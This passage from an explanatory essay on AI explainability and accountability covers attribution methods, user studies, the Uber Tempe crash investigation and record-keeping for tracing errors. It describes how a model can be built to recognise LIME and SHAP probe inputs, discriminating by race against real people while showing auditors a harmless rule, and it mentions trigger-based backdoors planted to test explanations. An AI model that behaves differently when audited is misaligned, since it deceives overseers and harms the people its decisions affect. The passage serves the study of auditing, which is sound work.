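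The theorem shows only that attributions cannot guarantee the right answer when almost any model is possible, not that they usually fail. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question precisely and running the model repeatedly to answer it. Here, that would mean entering an income of €49,000 and checking the model's output.

### Explanations from an interested party

The organisation that makes a decision usually produces the explanation too, and it may prefer one that makes the decision look fair. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to build a model that hides its bias from LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones, so a hidden part of the system can be trained to tell them apart. The system then discriminates by race against real people but applies a harmless rule to the artificial cases, and LIME and SHAP mostly describe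 the harmless rule.

Such a deception takes deliberate effort. An auditor could try to catch it by rerunning real applications with only the race changed, since these are harder to distinguish from unaltered ones. The test requires access to the model, which an applicant rarely has.

In 2022, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues examined situations in which the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. Bove and colleagues report that Bordt's group regards explaining a model afterwards as underdetermined, because nothing in the model settles which of several explanations is right. A dishonest bank could therefore run several methods, or one method with several baselines, and send an applicant whichever result suited it, and every number in the letter might still be correct.

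A regulator could reduce this freedom by fixing the method, the baseline and the other settings before anyone makes a complaint. The bank would then have to use the same comparison for every applicant. Someone would still have to defend that comparison, but the bank could not choose it after seeing the results. An auditor who can run the model directly has less need for the bank's explanation, because they can test a suspicion on the model itself.

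### Better tests of faithfulness

A common way to test whether a method's explanations are faithful is to delete the inputs it ranks as most important. The method passes if the model's confidence falls sharply.

He and colleagues found a serious problem with this test. In one example from their model for finding security flaws, deleting the 20 per cent of words ranked highest by the simple gradient method reduced the model's score by 72.33 per cent, and the figure for integrated gradients was 72.39 per cent. Deleting 20 per cent of the words at random reduced it by 88.13 per cent, so random selection, which uses no information about the model, would have ranked above both methods. This is probably because deletion leaves damaged code unlike any in the model's training data. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted parts, so a tester can choose a replacement that favours a particular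 method.

They therefore propose tests in which they know what the model is learning. In one, they train the model to give a chosen answer whenever a small mark, called a trigger, appears in the input, and they save copies of the model during training. The model relies more on the trigger as training proceeds, so a faithful explanation should highlight it more in later copies. In one example, the simple gradient method followed this trend almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.607 for LIME.

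With these tests, He and colleagues found that integrated gradients and some related methods worked well even on complex data, where the deletion tests had suggested that every method failed. Some of the earlier pessimism may therefore have come from bad tests. The results depended heavily on the settings, and they criticise choosing settings that produce the most understandable picture without checking whether it is faithful. The tests still measure how well a method finds faults that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than unknown ones.

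### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read. She reasoned that an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that sometimes differs from the model will be wrong in some cases, and the person affected may be unable to tell whether it is wrong in her case.

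*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The position paper's contributors, who come from many universities and technology companies, would rather have experts verify a system's results than have the results explained to users. They accept, however, that explanation methods help developers with tasks such as debugging.

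Their argument is strongest against methods such as LIME that substitute a simpler model. It is weaker against counterfactual explanations, which can correctly describe part of a model's behaviour, as Buijsman replied to Durán and Jongsma.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee, for example, motivated SHAP by observing that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. But Rudin argued that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and income. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, the court tool that ProPublica investigated.

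The example shows that, in that case, a court need not accept secrecy to get accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about tasks such as recognising tumours in scans, where the inputs are millions of pixels with no individual meaning. Test results can also exaggerate a complex model's advantage. In the newsgroup experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the model that scored higher on the test posts was much worse than the other because it relied on accidental features of the data.

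Banks and hospitals can settle this dispute for their own purposes by training both a readable model and a complex one, then testing them on recent cases, including cases from places that supplied no training data. If the readable model does as well, they have little reason to choose the other. If it does worse, they know how many more mistakes it would make and can weigh them against the benefit of being able to check each decision.

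Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of explanations but argues that organisations in many fields no longer have the choice she described, because a decision tree cannot replace a large language model. Leonelli proposes using the language model only to read documents and write up results. A Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit variables and the probabilities that connect them, would do the reasoning in between.

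In an application for state benefits, the language model might extract the claimant's employment status, income and residency. The network would then calculate whether she was eligible and flag any values that were inconsistent with each other. She could challenge a particular value or a particular link in the network.

This design is untested, and Leonelli describes translating ordinary language into the network's variables as an unsolved problem. If the language model misread a letter and recorded the claimant as employed, the network might still reject her claim, but she could find the false entry in the record.

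## Whether explanations help people find and correct errors

Even a faithful explanation supports accountability only if the reader can tell when something is wrong. Researchers can test this by planting a fault in a model, showing people explanations of its outputs and recording whether they notice the fault. Explanations have made little difference in most of these experiments, although experts have used them to discover serious faults in real models.

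### Planted faults

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* tested whether feature attributions showed each of three kinds of fault: faults in the training data, in the model's parameters and in the images given to the finished model. It then tested whether people who saw the attributions could tell that the model was faulty.

Attributions did best at revealing a bad pattern in the training data. The researchers trained a model to distinguish birds from dogs using pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds so well that it was 97 per cent accurate at sorting pictures of sky and bamboo that contained no animals. All fifteen attribution methods marked the background as important. Their maps scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a reference map of the background, on a scale where identical images score 1 and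 random noise scores close to 0.

Wrong labels were much harder to see. The researchers swapped the labels on 10 per cent of the training pictures, so that some dogs were labelled as birds. They then compared maps of the same picture from a model trained with the right label and a model trained with the wrong one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer looking at the map of a mislabelled picture would have had little reason to suspect the label. The researchers thought methods that rank training examples might suit this task better.

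To imitate a coding mistake that wipes part of a model, the researchers repeated the earlier test with randomised weights. Guided backpropagation and several related methods failed it again. Finally, the researchers gave models pictures unlike any in their training data. Some of the resulting maps looked much like those from a suitable model, even though the two models ranked the pixels quite differently, so a developer checking by eye could miss the problem.

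The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells models for recognising animals. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. A sound model received a median rating of 4 with two of the attribution methods and 3 with integrated gradients. A model trained on wrong labels received 1 or 2, but mostly because the testers noticed that it named the wrong breeds. The predictions also led them to reject models with random parameters and models facing unfamiliar breeds.

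The model that relied on backgrounds received median ratings of 2, 2 and 3. Most testers said the maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model. The attributions had revealed this fault more clearly than any other, but testers were less willing to reject this model than the models with other faults.

The researchers caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise the dogs themselves. A loan officer cannot tell from an application whether the applicant will repay, so she might pay more attention to an explanation, but she would also have no obvious way to check it.

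### Faults that nobody suspects

A developer often does not know which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help in such cases. In one test, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate age from hand X-rays. Adding the tag to other X-rays usually changed the model's answer to "pre-puberty", which confirmed that the model relied on it. In other models, the misleading signal was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

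The attributions highlighted the tag in X-rays that contained it. But they also partly highlighted the tag when the model did not use it, which could lead an engineer to reject a sound model. No attribution method reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

An engineer who did not suspect the tag might examine only X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps for these X-rays would not warn her. The fault did change the maps for three of the four attribution methods, where maps from faulty and sound models had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an engineer who has only the faulty model cannot make this comparison.

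The researchers also asked 200 people to rate models, and told some of them about the possible misleading signals. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group saw attributions, and a second saw a ranking of the training examples that had most influenced the output. A third saw concept activations, which measure how much an output depends on a concept the user chooses, such as a hospital tag. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale.

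| What participants saw | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activations | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the signal and saw concept activations gave the faulty model a median rating below 3. Someone has to choose a concept before this method can test for it, so it is more useful for confirming a suspected problem than for discovering a new one.

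The ratings are a little more encouraging than the paper's title. People who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a 4, while those who saw any type of explanation gave it a 3 or less. Some of this drop was probably general doubt, since unwarned participants who saw influential training examples also gave the sound model only a 3. The attributions lowered only the faulty model's rating. But a 3 means the tester is unsure and might still let a hospital use the model.

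### An explanation that gives away the answer

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested whether people would do better with better explanations by drawing saliency maps that revealed the right answer. They trained one model to detect trains and buses, and a second model for the same task on faulty data, in which pictures of cars, vans and trucks replaced those of trains and buses.

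After studying 32 examples, participants decided which of two models was more likely to be right about each of 12 new pictures, and which one a company should use at a station. Some participants saw no maps, some saw ordinary maps, and others saw the ideal maps, whose highlighting always differed between the two models in a way that indicated the better one.

Participants without maps answered 67.8 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 75.6 per cent for those who had the ideal maps throughout. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.249). But only 42 people took part, divided among seven settings, so each figure comes from about six people. The experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of eight percentage points, as Im and colleagues acknowledge.

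The ideal maps did seem to draw attention to the fault. Of the participants who saw them, 41.7 per cent mentioned how the models handled cars and other vehicles, compared with 16.7 per cent of those without maps. Im and colleagues suggest that other participants also noticed the fault but did not think it was important.

How people used the maps may also have mattered. Participants who had maps only for the 32 examples often compared each new picture with similar ones they had already seen. Those who also had maps for the new pictures mostly interpreted each map on its own, which may be why they overlooked simple patterns. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) also found that people learned from the maps about some of the features a model responded to, but got very limited help in predicting its output for new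 images.

### Readable models and large mistakes

A readable model, which Rudin proposes using in place of an opaque one, can also distract people from its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers published their hypotheses in advance.

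All participants saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, but only some saw the model's formula. The simplest formula used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This made the model overprice apartments with unusually many bathrooms. To test whether people would correct such a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

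In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's price. But they did not follow that price more closely on ordinary apartments, where most people would have done better to accept it. On the invented apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, produced the same result (p < 0.001).

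Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Participants who could predict the model's price may also have used it as the starting point for their own estimate.

The experiments involved members of the public and a single type of model, so trained loan officers might behave differently. The experiments also concern how people use a readable model to make individual decisions. An auditor who reads the formula to look for weaknesses has a different task and may well benefit.

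### Doctors with a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0 per cent accurate.

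Each clinician then received advice from AI models on six patients. The model was reasonably accurate for three of them, but the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had based its answer on. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

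| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good, and the heatmaps did not significantly reduce that harm. The researchers estimated the heatmaps' benefit at 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have helped somewhat or done slight harm, but they are unlikely to have prevented most of the harm from the biased model.

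Some of these heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means as well as the explanation itself. A clinician might not realise that a highlighted bone meant the model was using age. The result matters for regulation because US Food and Drug Administration guidance says the logic of such models should be transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

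Some studies in which explanations appear to help do not test whether people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but it used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. The explanations may have persuaded clinicians to accept good advice, which is useful, but the study cannot show whether they would have rejected bad advice.

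In another experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* notes that the second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

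### Over-reliance

An explanation can make a wrong answer look well supported, which encourages over-reliance, meaning that people follow a system's output when it is wrong. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) cites an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was right.

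Pafla and colleagues asked 136 people to answer questions about short passages with help from a system that was wrong half the time. Some saw only the system's answers. Others also saw words highlighted by a person or by an attribution method, or a written explanation, in some cases from ChatGPT. No group performed significantly better than the others. The highest scores came from people who saw highlights from integrated gradients, an attribution method, even though these highlights received the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust. Across the study, people who trusted the system more tended to do worse.

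People who distrust a system that is wrong half the time will often be right, so the link between trust and poor performance might be weaker with a more accurate system. Language models have also improved considerably since 2024, so the findings about ChatGPT's explanations may not hold for current systems. However, clearer explanations would not necessarily help people find errors, because they may only make wrong answers more convincing.

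This makes it risky to judge explanations by how much people like them. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether maps gave enough information to understand a model's decision and whether they trusted its classification. High ratings on these questions would not show that the students could recognise a wrong classification. The same problem applies to one of the best-designed studies in the review of medical imaging. It measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, and its 118 participants preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME and another attribution method.

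Comparisons of actual performance are less common. Pafla and colleagues describe a meta-review that started with hundreds of studies and judged only nine suitable for its analysis. It found that adding explanations to AI advice had no significant effect on how accurately people classified cases. Even Buijsman, who defends explanations, found evidence that was not much more encouraging in his 2026 survey.

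Other remedies have had some success. In their third experiment, with 1,000 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate every apartment's price before they saw the model. Those who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who did not. The researchers suggest that people who make their own estimate first are more likely to notice unusual details.

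A fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who were warned gave estimates further from the model's inflated prices. As before, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the mistake when they had no warning, but it made no significant difference when they had one. A bank could use a similar warning for an applicant with ten years of credit history but a recorded income of only €4,000. The warning would not require an explanation of the model, but someone would have to decide in advance what counts as unusual.

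In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which means designing software so that people have to think before they accept its advice, for example by making them wait for it or give their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people disliked the ones that worked best. A bank that chose its software by asking loan officers what they preferred might therefore reject the most effective version.

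### Faults that experts have found

Explanations have a better record when developers use them to investigate a model. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier was recognising horses partly by a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. They grouped the attribution maps of many images and found a group of horse pictures whose maps concentrated on the tag. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the model classified the car as a horse.

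Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found a similar fault in models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The models performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, which suggested that they had learned something specific to their training data. Attribution maps showed that the models relied partly on marks outside the lungs, including the letters that technicians place on X-rays to mark left and right.

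Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME with people. They deliberately trained a bad model that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model before seeing explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as something the model might be using rose from 12 to 25. In another experiment, people with no machine-learning experience used LIME to choose words to remove from a model that classified newsgroup posts, and the model became more accurate on new posts. This is direct evidence that explanations can help people correct a model as well as find fault with it.

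In all these cases, the fault was visible once someone knew where to look. Most people can see that snow and source tags in a picture are not part of the animal. A blurred background is harder to spot, and a highlighted bone does not obviously indicate age.

The investigators could also compare cases. Lapuschkin's group would have learned much less from a single horse picture, because the tag might have mattered only in that one. Ribeiro's students saw mistakes alongside correct predictions, which gave them a reason to ask what the mistakes had in common. DeGrave's group had a similar reason to be suspicious because of the results at other hospitals.

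Finally, experts could test their suspicions by changing the input and running the model again. Adebayo and colleagues recommend that people who use attributions do something similar, first deciding which signal the model might be relying on and then examining cases that contain it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did much the same with their own model. They saw from its formula that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and they used this to invent the apartment on which their participants failed to correct the model.

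An explanation is more likely to reveal a fault to a bank's developers, who can compare thousands of applications, than to a loan officer deciding one case under time pressure. The officer sees only the chart for that case and may read it as support for the score.

These experiments provide less evidence about whether an applicant can find errors in her own case, because no participant had to check a decision about their own life. They judged pictures, apartments, text passages and other people's illnesses. An applicant may recognise a false fact about herself, such as a wrong income, more easily than an expert could.

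## Tracing an error through a system's records

An applicant who notices a wrong income in her file cannot tell which company or program introduced the error. To find out, an investigator needs records made before she complained.

*From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) reports that the word "traceability" comes from logistics, where it means the ability to follow goods through every operation in their production. Kroll's broader definition in *Outlining Traceability* also requires connecting records of what a system did to its design and purpose, so that a reader can understand why it behaves as it does. A bank, for example, would need to keep its reasons for choosing a cut-off as well as a log of scores. Kroll compared the demands for traceability in AI principles and policy documents from around the world with the tools available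 to meet them, and found gaps.

### Following data between organisations

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) applies the same idea to systems that several organisations run together. Provenance is a record of where data came from and what was done to it. Decision provenance also covers what went into each decision, what kind of decision it was and what happened as a result. It includes choices people made while designing the system.

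Data often become hard to follow when they pass between programs or companies. Singh and colleagues observe that this can make it hard to tell where something went wrong, or even which companies were involved. When companies share personal data, each should therefore record who sent the data to whom, when, on what basis and under what conditions. Singh and colleagues make this point mainly about data protection law, but the same records would let an investigator trace a wrong income figure from the bank back to the payroll company.

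The record of effects matters when repairing an error. If a bank wrongly records a default and reports it to a credit agency, other lenders may use the entry to refuse the same person. Correcting the bank's own database would leave any copies held by the agency and other lenders in place.

Decision provenance was a proposal, and Singh and colleagues say that putting it into practice needs more research. It also depends on every organisation in the chain keeping records. If the payroll company keeps no record of what it sent, the investigator can establish what the bank received but not who made the error.

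### The steps of a trace

Kacianka and colleagues note that engineers already study similar problems under names such as "fault localization" and "error tracing". They also cite researchers who analyse faults in embedded systems, the computers built into machines, by asking what would have happened if a component had behaved differently.

Suppose the fictional bank lends to anyone who scores at least 100. An applicant with an income of €42,000, nine years of credit history and one missed payment should score (2 × 42) + (3 × 9) − 10 = 101. But the previous night, a software release accidentally restored an older version of the model, which deducts 20 points for a missed payment instead of 10. She scores 84 + 27 − 20 = 91, and the bank refuses her. Everything in her file is correct, so she would find nothing to dispute in a copy of it.

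An investigator could trace the error in six steps:

1. Identify the wrong output and the standard it breached. The output is the refusal with a score of 91, and the standard is the bank's decision to use the newer model. This step needs the stored result and the document approving that model. Without the document, nobody can say that 91 is wrong.
2. Recover the inputs exactly as the model received them, along with the model version, the cut-off and anything a loan officer did. This needs a log written at the time. The customer database is a poor substitute, because someone may have updated it since.
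3. Replay the decision by running the recorded version on the recorded inputs, which should again give 91. This needs an archived copy of every version. If the log omits the version, the investigator will probably run the newer model and get 101. She will then know that something is missing from the record, but not what.
4. Compare the case with a correct one. Someone with identical figures applied a day earlier and scored 101, so the investigator looks at what changed in between and finds the release. This needs records of decisions that nobody complained about. A bank that keeps only disputed cases would have to search the whole system.
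5. Change one component at a time until the output is right. Replacing only the model version raises the score to 101. This needs a test system in which engineers can swap parts separately. If they can only install a complete update, they may get the right score without learning which change produced it.
6. Check that the repair prevents similar errors. The bank reruns every application since the release and finds, for example, that refused applicants with one missed payment and a score of at least 90 should have passed. It also needs the release history to learn how the old version returned. Without these records, it can help only the person who complained.

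If two faults may have occurred together, the investigator has to use the fifth step to test combinations of changes. If the bank was running the approved version and every other component worked, the fault may be in the model's training examples, and finding it takes different methods.

This trace doesn't require an explanation of the model, but one could save time. Comparing the two applicants' attributions would show that their scores differed only in the points for missed payments.

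### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was in control, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, looked for the cause. The NTSB does not decide who is legally liable, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

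The wrong output was clear because the car hit her at 39 miles per hour without having braked. The standard for judging the system was less obvious. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system had reported no sensor or system failures, and it handled the emergency as Uber had designed it to. An investigator who checked the system only against its specification might have found little wrong, so the NTSB examined whether the specification was safe.

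Uber gave investigators the system's data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor recordings. The investigators used these to establish how the system had classified the woman and what path it had predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
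| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before it. The design rules explain the delay. Whenever the system changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and it generally expected vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane to follow that lane. It also had no rule for anticipating that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

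Other rules explain why the car did not brake hard. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the employee to intervene, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. By then it could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

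The investigators found these faults without explaining how the perception software produced its labels. The NTSB regarded classification errors as foreseeable in a system still under development, and criticised Uber for not having enough safeguards against them.

Its account of the labels is less satisfying. It says the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk, but it also describes how the system handled people away from crosswalks whom it did classify as pedestrians. An explanation of the classifier might have helped Uber's engineers resolve this apparent contradiction.

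### Testing what would have prevented the crash

Uber switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking during automated driving. Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's automated driving system because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it may have overstated the benefit. However, a British organisation, Thatcham Research, got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Its car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

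The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber replayed the crash's sensor data through software from September 2018. Uber reported that this version would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. But the new software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, no longer delayed braking, and included other changes, so the replay could not show which change would have been enough to save the pedestrian.

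Evidence that the repair was safe in other situations was also limited. Uber reported that removing the one-second delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, whereas the car in Tempe had been travelling at up to 45. Uber's tests did not show how often false alarms would occur at the higher speed, where they could have more serious consequences.

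### From the driver's seat to the company

The employee told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving and had been using the system's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The police obtained records from video-streaming companies showing that her account streamed a television programme throughout the trip. A camera inside the car filmed her looking down for about five seconds, then looking up about one second before impact.

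The investigators also had to establish whether the driver could have seen the woman. The police drove the same car towards an officer with a bicycle, in the same lighting, and the person driving could see the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

The investigators named the employee's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. They then examined why nobody had noticed or prevented her behaviour. Uber had put two people in each test car, but changed to one about five months before the crash. The company had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers.

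Uber could not document how often it made such checks, because it recorded a check only when it found a violation. It had caught 18 employees breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Without the total number of checks, nobody could tell whether violations were rare or common.

Uber's test division also had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The NTSB's list of contributing factors included the division's poor risk assessment, its ineffective supervision, and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. The NTSB also mentioned the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle tests.

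An attentive employee would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Volvo's braking system might have done the same, and Uber's later software might have prevented the crash. Replays can identify several such changes, but not which failure deserves the most blame. The NTSB had to judge what a company should do when it tests an unfinished system on public roads.

### Records held by the company under investigation

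Only Uber's system had recorded how the software classified the woman. The investigators found Uber's data on the car's movements consistent with data from Volvo's equipment, but they could not use Volvo's data to confirm the classifications. The group that examined the automation included the chief of staff of Uber's test division and an adviser from Volvo. The investigators probably needed their expertise, but including them made the investigation partly dependent on the companies whose conduct it was examining.

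The records about the employee were stronger evidence because they came from several sources. Uber had the tablet log and the video, while the streaming companies had the viewing records. An ombudsman investigating a refused loan may have only the bank's log.

A bank could make later tampering with its log easier to detect by regularly depositing digital fingerprints of the log with an outside organisation. A digital fingerprint is a code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The fingerprints would not reveal that an entry was false or missing from the start.

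### Changing models and varying outputs

An organisation that rents a model from a supplier may not know exactly which model it is using. The supplier might update the model but keep its name, so the name in the organisation's log would still be correct but would not be enough to replay an earlier decision. *From Traceability to Justifiability*, an August 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, quotes a study, *Silent Updates*, that examined nine model providers and seven hosting companies. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in use was the one described in its documentation.

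The preprint also surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that organisations use to release software or run AI models. It found none that recorded, by default, a fingerprint of everything that determines a system's behaviour, including the model version, its instructions and its settings. Of the 27 platforms for running models and AI agents, 16 gave each version a fixed number by default. These numbers are useful labels, but matching labels cannot prove that two configurations are identical. The survey may have missed undocumented features, and its results could soon be out of date.

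A replay may not reproduce the original answer even when the records are complete. Large language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Recording the random numbers helps, but small differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic may still change the answer.

Suppose a bank's chat assistant gives a certain piece of bad advice in 2 per cent of runs. A single replay would have a 98 per cent chance of missing the fault, and an investigator would need 149 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The bank should therefore save the original answer rather than rely on reproducing it. To test a repair, it has to compare how often the fault occurs before and after, because a single good answer is weak evidence that the repair worked.

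### Privacy and cost

A log detailed enough to replay a loan decision contains the applicant's income and payment history, which other people could steal or misuse. The evidence in Tempe was more intrusive because it included video of an employee at work and her viewing history. Recording people this closely may be reasonable when they supervise a dangerous machine, but would be much harder to justify for loan officers.

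A bank can reduce the risk by deleting applicants' data sooner than its records of model versions and settings, which need not contain personal information. The remaining records would still show which model was running on a given day. But the bank could no longer rerun the decision about an applicant whose data it had deleted unless she could supply the same information again.

Full investigations also take a lot of time and staff. The NTSB published its conclusions 20 months after the crash, and its team included specialists in roads, vehicles, human behaviour and data recorders. No bank would commit that much to one refused loan, but it could log versions and inputs automatically for every decision and reserve full traces for serious or repeated errors.

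### When a complete trace is not enough

Even perfect records may not show that a decision was justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* distinguishes three questions about a system's history. Provenance is about where something came from, traceability is about how things are related, and justifiability is about whether the evidence available at the time was enough to permit the next step. Only a test of justifiability can show that the step should not have gone ahead.

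The preprint applies this distinction to releases, in which an organisation moves an AI system from one stage to the next, such as from testing into use. A release is justifiable if it meets four conditions:

- the organisation releases the same software that it evaluated;
- the model, instructions and other settings that affect behaviour are also the same;
- the test results come from that configuration, not an earlier one; and
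- someone with the necessary authority approved this particular release, in the right order relative to the evidence.

Suppose the fictional bank releases version 6 of its credit model. Its records link the release to a test report and to the signature of the manager who approved it, so an investigator can trace every step. But the report describes version 5, which means the bank had no evidence that version 6 worked. If the report and the model had carried fingerprints, an automatic check could have compared them and blocked the release.

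The preprint describes a real release with a similar weakness. An organisation's automated process approved the release based on 14 records, and the field that should have identified the tested system was empty in all of them. The process's own checks did not detect this.

Such a check can establish that the evidence concerns the right system, but not that the evidence is good or that the manager read it. The preprint also does not test the idea on individual decisions such as loan refusals. The Tempe case shows why human judgement is still necessary. The NTSB easily learned when and why Uber removed the second employee from its cars. Uber wanted to run more cars and thought the tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. To see that this was a poor reason, the investigators had to draw on research into how badly people supervise machines that rarely fail.

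## Tracing an error to the training data

Investigators can use training-data attribution to look for a fault in the past cases a model learned from. Unlike feature attribution, it estimates how much individual training examples contributed to an output.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, begin by asking how a model's prediction would change if one example had never been in the training data. The direct way to find out, called leave-one-out retraining, is to remove the example, retrain the model on the rest and compare the two models' predictions.

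### Five past borrowers

Suppose a simple model predicts an applicant's risk from five past borrowers. The bank's records label three of them "default" and two "repaid", so the default rate is 0.6. The model refuses an applicant if the rate exceeds 0.5. One of the "default" labels is wrong, because that borrower repaid in full.

| Borrower removed | Defaults among the rest | Default rate | Decision |
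|---|---|---|---|
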